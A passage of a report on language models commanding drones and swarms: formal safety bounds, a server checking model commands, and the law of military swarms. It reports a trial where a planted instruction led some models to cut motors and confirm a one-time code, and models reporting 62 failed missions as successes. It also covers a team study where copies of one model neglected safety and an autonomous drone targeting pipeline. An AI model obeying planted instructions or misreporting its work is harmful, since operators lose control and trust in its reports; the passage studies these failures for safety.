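Only the first reading allows a robot to cross A on its way to B. A planner given the first formula can satisfy it and still take the robot through A, which the user wanted it to avoid.

Fushimi and colleagues' method keeps every grammatical reading of a sentence and scores its plausibility. It found all the readings that the researchers had identified by hand in 12 test sentences. ChatGPT found 11 of the 14 readings of the five ambiguous sentences. The scores are a poor guide to safety, though, because the top-scoring reading of each ambiguous sentence applied the ban to only part of the mission. The researchers suggest showing users the path that follows from each reading, which is much safer than taking the top-scoring one.

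Most translators return a single formula. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) count a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula. They compared two large general-purpose models with their own small model, which runs on a robot's computer. The tasks are for ground robots, but similar formulas would work for drones.

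| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting places, moving objects and taking photos | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Formula structures absent from the small model's training | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Even the best result, 97.2% of 599 commands, means about 17 wrong formulas.

In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. The model then matched the reference formula for 98.0% of 4,000 new sentences, up from 45.2% before training. The new sentences came from the same collection as the training pairs, so accuracy on a real operator's wording could be lower.

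All these percentages are based on the assumption that each sentence has one correct formula. Every error also counts equally, so leaving out the road counts as much as getting a deadline wrong by a second.

Ping and colleagues also tested a real drone by ordering it to search three rescue areas within 60 seconds and avoid all no-fly zones. It completed the task and detected a person in one area. But the formula only required the drone to be inside each area at some moment, so a drone that crossed only a corner of each would also have satisfied it.

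If no path satisfies the formula, their system relaxes it. A language model chooses whether to loosen a time limit or another task condition, and an optimiser works out by how much. In one simulation, a 20-second deadline became 30 seconds. The system never relaxes obstacle avoidance or no-fly zones. In the field example, extra time wouldn't help, so the system would have to give up the squares near the road or shrink the 30-metre margin. The choice would depend on whether the translation had marked the road as a no-fly zone. Either way, the operator should know about the change before take-off.

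### When to ask the operator

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, proposes a gate that decides whether a robot should carry out an order, ask about it or refuse. The operator assigns a cost to each mistake. In Derner's example, carrying out an ambiguous order costs 5, asking about a clear one costs 1, and asking about an ambiguous one costs nothing. If an order is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the expected costs are

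5(1 − p) for carrying it out, and p for asking.

The robot should therefore act only if p is above 5/6. If the order might be unsafe rather than ambiguous, the penalty is 20 for acting on an unsafe order and 2 for asking about one, which raises the threshold to 18/19.

The gate estimates these probabilities from ten sampled answers and the model's own ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk. In text-only tests with three small models, it approved none of 142 unsafe orders for household and other robots. However, a gate like this measures only the model's uncertainty about the order. If the model's map shows one road and the operator is looking at another, that uncertainty can be low despite the mismatch.

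A simpler precaution is a fixed list of actions. The system in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) assigns each spoken order to one of 13 actions, such as "survey" or "abort", and labels unclear orders "unknown". It also rejects actions that a drone can't perform at that moment, such as landing when it isn't flying. These checks stop nonsensical commands, but they would still accept "survey the field" if the system had missed the part about the road.

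### A server between the model and the aircraft

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) treats the language model as an "untrusted commander". The harness, a program on the ground, sends the operator's request to the model with a list of 98 functions it can call, such as taking off or flying to a point. The model replies with a function call, which the harness forwards to a server called DroneServer. If the call passes the server's checks, DroneServer sends the command to the aircraft. The harness returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the mission finished.

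The onboard autopilot keeps the drone stable throughout. Language models are far too slow to do that, since their typical response times range from 0.6 to 3.1 seconds across models. In 3.1 seconds, a drone at 10 m/s covers 31 metres, more than the margin beside the road in the example.

DroneServer applies the same fixed checks to every call:

- Is the sender allowed to give this command?
- Does the aircraft's current state permit it?
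- Are similar commands arriving too often?
- Are the altitude, speed and coordinates within limits?
- Is the target inside the geofence?

If the checks themselves hit an error, DroneServer blocks the call. The checks add about a tenth of a millisecond. They are a form of runtime assurance, although DroneServer mostly refuses bad commands instead of switching to a backup controller.

Before a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, the server also sends the model an "are you sure?" message with a one-time code. The command runs only if the model sends the code back.

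#### What the trials found

Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 trials. In each, one language model flew one mission. Of these trials, 1,010 were simulated, most of them with eleven models and two common autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. The other 27 used small real quadcopters in netted cages, and 25 of those passed. All the trials tested command of single aircraft, so none tested interaction within a swarm.

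| Simulated test | Result |
|---|---|
| Routine missions, such as flying a square | 8 of 11 models passed at least 90% of trials on ArduPilot, and 7 on PX4 |
| The same, if a ten-second hover must also last about ten seconds | 1 model on ArduPilot and 3 on PX4 |
| An order to fly to a point 50 km away, outside the geofence | No aircraft left the fence in 110 trials |
| A planted instruction to cut the motors and erase the logs | 2 of 11 models ran a destructive command |
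| Finding the nearest hospital on a map service, flying there and returning | 37 of 51 trials passed |
| Supervising a long survey | 3 of 9 trials passed |

Ramos Silva and Burke repeated some failed flights after fixing their own server, but did not replace any successful ones. They acknowledge that the pass rates for the repeated missions are therefore upper estimates.

In 62 of the 110 geofence trials, the model sent a command to fly out, and the server refused every time. In the other 48, the model sent no such command. An older server without a geofence let the aircraft leave in 9 of 30 trials. The fence clearly helps, but all 62 refusals came from the same order to fly to a distant point, so they are weak evidence of how it handles targets just outside the boundary. The fence also limits only horizontal position (a separate check limits altitude), and it can't block commands that reach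 the aircraft from another ground station.

The one-time code was much less effective. Grok 4.20 with its reasoning mode switched off followed the planted instruction in all ten trials and returned the code each time. The simulated aircraft was on the ground with its motors off, so it didn't fall. The code wouldn't prevent a misreading either, because a model that has chosen the wrong field can confirm its own choice. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a confirmation that the model can neither read nor send, such as a button for the operator, but they haven't built one.

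#### Why the model cannot carry the safety argument

Ramos Silva and Burke argue that a language model cannot be formally verified with present methods, because its answers are probabilistic, it has billions of parameters, and no specification defines the correct response to an ordinary sentence. Safety must therefore depend on the checks between the model and the aircraft, the autopilot's failsafes, and human override. In the cages, a safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors without involving the model or the server.

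The argument is convincing for bounds that engineers can state in advance. Draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is similar. It would allow a general-purpose language model only up to assurance level D, the level that Giacomossi and colleagues gave their swarm software, and only if the model could contribute to a slight degradation at worst.

The evidence for the checks is still limited. Ramos Silva and Burke designed and ran all the tests, found and repaired faults in the safety layer as they went, and have not formally verified it. A radio switch is also a crude override for a swarm, since cutting every drone's motors would bring them all down.

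### Permitted commands that add up to the wrong flight

A checker can reject a waypoint over the road because it breaks a bound. But if the language model sends the drones to search the neighbouring field instead of the one the operator asked for, and both fields are inside the geofence, the checker will allow every command.

The most common failure of this kind in the trials accounted for 20 flights. The server returned "success" when the aircraft accepted a movement command, and the model sent the next command before the aircraft had arrived. In a search, this could leave parts of the field unphotographed. Timing was also poor, because a model can let time pass only by making another function call. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, models came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials.

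The operator can't rely on the model to report such failures. Of the 124 trials that failed, the model reported 62 as successes. Of these reports, 28 were based on a server message that was false or easy to misread, and the other 34 had no support from the server. One final message said the mission was complete but gave a position 1,209 metres from the launch point.

Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that whichever component tracks the mission should also report whether it is complete. DroneServer can do this itself. In one test, a simple script sent it a survey. The flight lasted 37.8 minutes and finished all 19 steps, even though the script was disconnected for four of those minutes.

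A script with no language model also passed all eight of the routine and safety missions it flew on ArduPilot. A script is therefore the better controller for a task known in advance. Models are more useful for tasks that nobody has scripted, such as finding the nearest hospital, but those are the tasks where interpretation matters most. Ramos Silva and Burke did not test ambiguous orders.

Tighter bounds would let a checker stop some wrong flights as violations. For example, a geofence drawn closely around the right field would keep the drones out of the neighbouring one. But somebody other than the model has to draw the fence, because a model that misreads the order would put the fence around the wrong field too. Something similar happened in Orlando, where the wrong heading moved the geofence along with the show.

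### A choreographer for up to 200 drones

In *SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4 designs a drone show to match a song. It receives the times of the beats and proposes movements. Much like the separation filters described earlier, a planner then adjusts the paths as little as it can to keep the drones apart and within their physical limits. A central computer sends each drone its positions. *Swarm-GPT* (Jiao, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version that was shown at three live events.

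Schuck and colleagues had a language model write the choreography in two ways. When the model had to give coordinates for every drone, about half of its plans were usable for 10 drones and fewer than 20% for 50 drones, and the share fell to zero as the swarm grew further. When it chose from 12 preset movements, such as a wave or a spiral, about 85% were usable for small swarms and about 65% for 200 drones. With an automatic error report and up to two more attempts, 85 to 100% of these plans succeeded. Each rate comes from only 15 plans per swarm size.

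A plan failed this test if its format was wrong or it sent two drones to the same place at once. Plans that passed could still bring drones too close together, especially between movements, so the planner had to separate them. In 15 performances with 20 drones, the planner moved the paths by an average of 8 centimetres when the model used preset movements and 23 centimetres when the model used coordinates. Schuck and colleagues simulated up to 200 drones and flew up to 20 indoors, with cameras tracking their positions.

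The planner doesn't check whether the show is what the user wanted. People can check this themselves, because the system computes the paths before take-off and can show them in simulation. Ten volunteers used written requests to make a show faster, higher or less circular, and they consistently succeeded, usually in about two minutes. A preview would also help with the field search, though a missed corner of the field is harder to notice than a show that is too slow.

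### When every drone has its own model

In all these systems, one model commands the aircraft. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists swarm coordination among the next directions for research on language-guided drones. If each drone had its own model, the group's behaviour would again depend on how the drones interact, and it could be bad even if each model behaved well on its own.

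*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in software and consulting tasks, using only Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model, wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They had to balance missed cases against cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than with a program written by a single copy. On a news-recommendation task, the same model's safety score fell by only 3 points, so the size of the gap is hard to predict.

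Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the whole program, and more likely to ignore a problem or leave it to others. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to put one member in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work.

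The same percentages may not apply to drones, but the mechanism could. Suppose four models each take a quarter of the field, and the shortest way home crosses the road. Each model could search its quarter correctly but leave the route home for others to check. A safety lead might catch this, but a fixed check on every drone's route would be more reliable, as long as a person had marked the right road.

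## Limits on military swarms

Some bounds on an armed swarm come from law. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians (distinction), to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality) and to take steps to reduce that harm (precaution). None of these rules gives a number that an engineer could put into a specification. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that applying them takes human judgement, however fast a machine can process data.

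Diplomats have therefore looked for limits that are easier to state. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. In 2023 it concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Scope can include the area and the number of strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants two stricter rules, under which autonomous weapons would never target people directly and would attack only objects that are military "by nature".

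| Limit | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whether the aim point lies inside a boundary | Where to draw the boundary, and who may be inside it |
| Duration | Whether the time limit has passed | How long the information behind the mission stays valid |
| Number of strikes | Whether the count has reached the maximum | Whether each strike is justified |
| Type of target | Whether an object resembles a known class, with some error rate | Whether this object is a lawful target now |
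| Human supervision | Whether somebody pressed "approve" | Whether that person understood the situation and had time to refuse |

The first three limits fit into one formula:

□ (strike → inside ∧ t ≤ T ∧ k ≤ N),

where "inside" means that the aim point is in the permitted area, t is the time since launch, and k is the number of strikes so far, including this one.

The limit on strikes applies to the swarm as a whole, which makes it harder to enforce. If each drone counts the strikes that its neighbours report, a lost message can lead two drones to make the "last" permitted strike. In the eight-drone tests in Nebraska, about 40% of messages were lost. If the limit is N, an operator can avoid the problem by distributing N permits before launch, each good for one strike. The total then can't exceed N, even if messages are lost. However, if a drone crashes, its unused permit is lost too, so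 the swarm may make fewer strikes than the operator wanted.

The ICRC's "by nature" rule would also make targets easier for software to identify. A tank is military by nature, but a house or a pickup truck becomes a military target only through its use, for example when soldiers fire from it, and a camera often can't show that use. The rule wouldn't remove the need for judgement, because a program can recognise a tank correctly and miss the bus full of civilians beside it.

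### Who chose the target

OFFSET, a programme of the US research agency DARPA, ran some of the largest field trials of mixed swarms. It aimed to support infantry in cities with up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots, and held six field experiments between 2018 and 2021. The contractor Raytheon BBN reported that one operator directed 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles in the last experiment, at Fort Campbell.

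The operator was the weak point in that experiment. A study led by Julie Adams of Oregon State University estimated the operator's workload and found that it often exceeded the overload threshold, although the operator still completed the missions. Approving individual strikes would add to that workload. If each drone proposed a target every ten minutes and a person needed 30 seconds to judge each proposal, one person could keep up with 20 drones, but 130 drones would produce 13 proposals a minute. OFFSET didn't test how well operators judge targets for a strike, because its vehicles were unarmed and printed markers stood in for many of the targets.

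Other demonstrations left different choices to the software.

| Test | A person chose | Software chose |
|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, 2021 | The task, such as surrounding a building | Vehicles and routes |
| Auterion, Florida, January 2026 | Three targets, and whether to strike | Navigation, formation, spacing and final approach |
| Auterion, Maryland, 2026 | A tank, five aim points on it and the moment of attack | Flight paths and tracking |
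| Sweden, January 2026 | The mission, the area and the start | Which vehicle to attack, and how |

Auterion makes drone software. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report, describes an Auterion demonstration on a Maryland farm. An operator launched five quadcopters and marked five patches on a Cold War tank in the leading drone's video. After the operator pressed a button, the drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each following its own patch. They struck the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges, and one drone caught fire.

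The drones guided themselves, but the operator had chosen the target only seconds before they struck. A drone flying at 20 m/s, for example, covers 200 metres in ten seconds. Someone could still walk up to the tank in that time, and a program that only follows a patch of pixels would not steer the drone away.

#### What the companies claim

Auterion's Florida test showed that one operator can direct three drones with live warheads to three separate targets. Auterion (2026) presents the test as proof that one soldier can deliver the combat power of "entire formations", and Defense and Munitions repeats a claim that a small unit with such drones can halt mechanised forces. The test supports neither claim, because the targets were inflatable tanks.

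Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, also told Resilience Media that the company had shown "swarms of 22 systems" with the US Marine Corps. InternetUA mentions two swarms of 11. If this was the same event, it was a smaller achievement than a single swarm of 22. Meier also claims 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them using software that helps identify the target, but a representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment. Those drones flew individually, so we can learn little about swarms from these figures.

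Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions. They help develop the software, and they don't say how many of those missions involved several drones working together. In the operations they describe, a person confirms the target.

#### A drone that picked its own target

The Swedish test gave software the most freedom. A small BAE Systems drone flew over a snow-covered test range with onboard AI from Scaleout. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, as InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports. People had set the mission's limits, and Amir (2026) stresses in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. A standby pilot had a working link throughout but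 didn't intervene.

The test therefore shows that a small aircraft can find, rank and attack a target using its onboard computer. It doesn't show how the drone would behave without a link or among civilian vehicles, and it involved only one drone. BAE's press release about the event doesn't mention the strike. Weapons that choose targets without a person aren't new, since Israel's Harpy, which can find and attack radar transmitters, has been in service since the 1990s.

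Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a system works, although it names a different aircraft and different targets and may describe another flight. The software goes through these steps:

1. Detect objects and assign each one to a class, such as "radar vehicle".
2. Estimate each object's position from its known size and its size in the image.
3. Rank the objects with a weighted score.
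4. Fly towards the highest-ranked one, or to its last known position if the camera loses it.
5. Steer onto it when the camera finds it again.

The ranking can change in flight, so the operator can't know in advance which vehicle the drone will attack. In its account, Scaleout mentions no term for civilian harm in the score, though proportionality would require somebody to weigh that harm.

Step 4 also affects the area limit. A vehicle that moves at 10 m/s and disappears for 30 seconds may be 300 metres away when the drone finds it again, or the drone may find a different vehicle of the same type. The software must therefore check the boundary both when it selects the target and just before it releases the weapon. Scaleout reports position errors of 1 to 2 metres, so the check needs at least that much margin. The Durham light show demonstrated that a drone's estimate of its own position can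 be wrong by much more.

#### Pickups outside the zone

The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme holds quarterly trials and aims to deliver "validated swarm packages", according to DefenseScoop (2026). In the June 2026 trial, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. InternetUA reports that some companies' drones proposed attacks on white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian and outside the area of operations. Human commanders rejected the proposals. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

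That would explain why the drones took the pickups for targets, but not why they proposed anything outside the zone. A simple boundary check should have removed those proposals before a commander saw them. The "by nature" rule would have excluded the pickups too, since a pickup isn't military by nature. The human supervisors caught these errors, but the two simpler limits could have stopped them earlier.

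A US Air Force colonel described a thought experiment in which a drone killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying its targets. In 2023, the story spread as news of a real simulation, but the Air Force denied having run one, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. The thought experiment illustrates how a badly chosen goal could lead a program to attack the person supervising it, but it isn't evidence that any drone has done so.

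### The Pentagon's rules for testing

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets US military policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

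Its main testing requirements are:

- Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the weapon under realistic conditions.
- The weapon must work as intended against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures.
- It must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.
- Testers must check it again after changes to its operation, including changes caused by machine learning.

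Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Engineers can use recorded positions and times to test the third requirement, which is close to the formula above, but they have no such test for "appropriate" human judgement. Even the definitions are disputed. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating them rather than replacing them.

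The retesting requirement fits modern practice least well. Scaleout's system can send new recognition models to whole swarms and combine what different units have learned in the field. The US directive would require new tests for such an update. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a tester would have to present the drones with about 300 civilian vehicles, and the drones would have to make no mistakes. Even a 1% error rate would be high for a swarm, because 100 drones that each examined ten civilian vehicles would produce about ten false targets.

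Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology cluster, tested whether drones from seven manufacturers could fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving target more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without a pilot. Six manufacturers passed, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026). The test measures only how reliably a drone reaches its target. An operator still decides when to activate the autonomous mode and has to judge whether the target is lawful.

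### An opponent whose software nobody knows

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has long argued that nobody can predict what happens when weapons with unknown programs meet. A model checker would need a model of both swarms, but neither side will give the other its code. Humans may also have little time to intervene. The U.S. Army's *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* describes a hypothetical battle in which automated guns share targets and destroy an attacking drone swarm in under two minutes.

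Two swarms that respond to each other's strikes can escalate in a feedback loop. Suppose swarm A answers each strike with two, and swarm B answers each strike with one. If B strikes once, A replies with two, B with two, A with four, and so on. If each reply took ten seconds, A's tenth reply would come after about three minutes and contain 1,024 strikes. A's engineers could not find the loop by testing A alone, because it also depends on B's rule.

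Engineers can prove a bound without predicting what an opponent will do, as they can for collisions inside one swarm. They can treat everything the opponent could physically do as a disturbance, just as they treat wind when computing a reachable set. A bound that holds for all these disturbances holds whatever program the opponent runs.

In the example, suppose A has only 20 permits. It uses 14 in its first three replies and the remaining 6 in its fourth, then stops. B only answers strikes, so it stops after 21. A's engineers can guarantee A's limit of 20 without knowing anything about B, but they can't guarantee that B will stop at 21, because a different program might keep firing.

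Other bounds depend more on what the opponent can do:

| Bound on one's own swarm | Does it survive an unknown opponent? |
|---|---|
| At most N strikes | Yes, with permits handed out before launch |
| No strike after time T | Yes, if every drone uses its own clock and allows for drift |
| No strike outside the area | Only if the opponent can't give the drones a false position |
| One's own drones never collide | Only if the opponent can't jam their messages or damage a drone |
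| No strike on a civilian object | No, because the opponent can deceive the recognition software |
| No collision with an enemy drone | No, if the enemy drone is faster |
| The mission succeeds | No |

All of this assumes that the opponent can't alter the swarm's own software. The simplest failure involves an enemy interceptor, because the separation filters described earlier split the braking between two drones, and an interceptor won't brake. If it flies at 30 m/s and starts 200 metres behind a drone fleeing at 20 m/s, it catches the drone in 20 seconds.

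A drone can stay within the area limit by refusing to strike whenever its position is in doubt. The opponent could then use a jammer to stop the whole swarm from striking, so commanders would be tempted to relax the rule. Civilian operators have less reason to do this, because they usually lose only a show or a delivery when a drone lands early.

The argument from unknown software holds for the course and outcome of a battle, but it doesn't rule out all verification. Limits on a swarm's own strikes can still be verified. These limits cap the damage that one side does, though they can't ensure that any particular strike is lawful.

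### The case for binding rules, and against

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 but failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Stanciuc, in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), attributes the failure to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. The states agreed to continue talks until 2028. That agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

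The draft from the talks, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. It calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted by ThePrint. Like "appropriate" in the US directive, this wording leaves the amount of control to be decided case by case.

Supporters of a treaty think states have discussed this for long enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them members of the CCW. UN Secretary-General António Guterres considers it morally repugnant for machines to take lives without human control and wants international law to forbid it. Other supporters see a gap in responsibility when a machine makes the choice, because existing law places duties on states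 and people. Small Wars Journal notes that commanders remain legally responsible, but that it becomes harder to reconstruct who decided what, and on what basis.

In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate made the opposing case, arguing that the draft's references to control and human judgement create no new standards beyond existing law and do not require direct human control throughout a weapon's use. Turkey opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty, and prefers a framework that records where states agree. Fink and Westlake make a military case for moving quickly. They argue that forces that must manage every drone separately can't act at the speed and scale of modern war. But they also want common NATO standards and human control of the decision to strike.

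Binding limits on area, duration, number of strikes and target type seem to have a stronger case than a general promise of human control, because each state could test its own weapons against them and the existing law that Turkey relies on doesn't set numerical limits. Turkey's point about constant control is also reasonable, since even the five drones in Maryland flew their last 200 metres without such control.

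Checking that other states comply would be much harder. Meier says that a human commander currently always checks the target before a strike, but that the technology already allows the whole process to run without one. An inspector examining the aircraft could not tell whether its owner would use it with that check, and an update could change its behaviour overnight.

Investigators can sometimes learn more after a strike. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Ukraine is a party to the war, so outside experts would need to examine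 the same wreckage. If they confirm the finding, the attack would have broken the ICRC's proposed rule, because a petrol station isn't military by nature.
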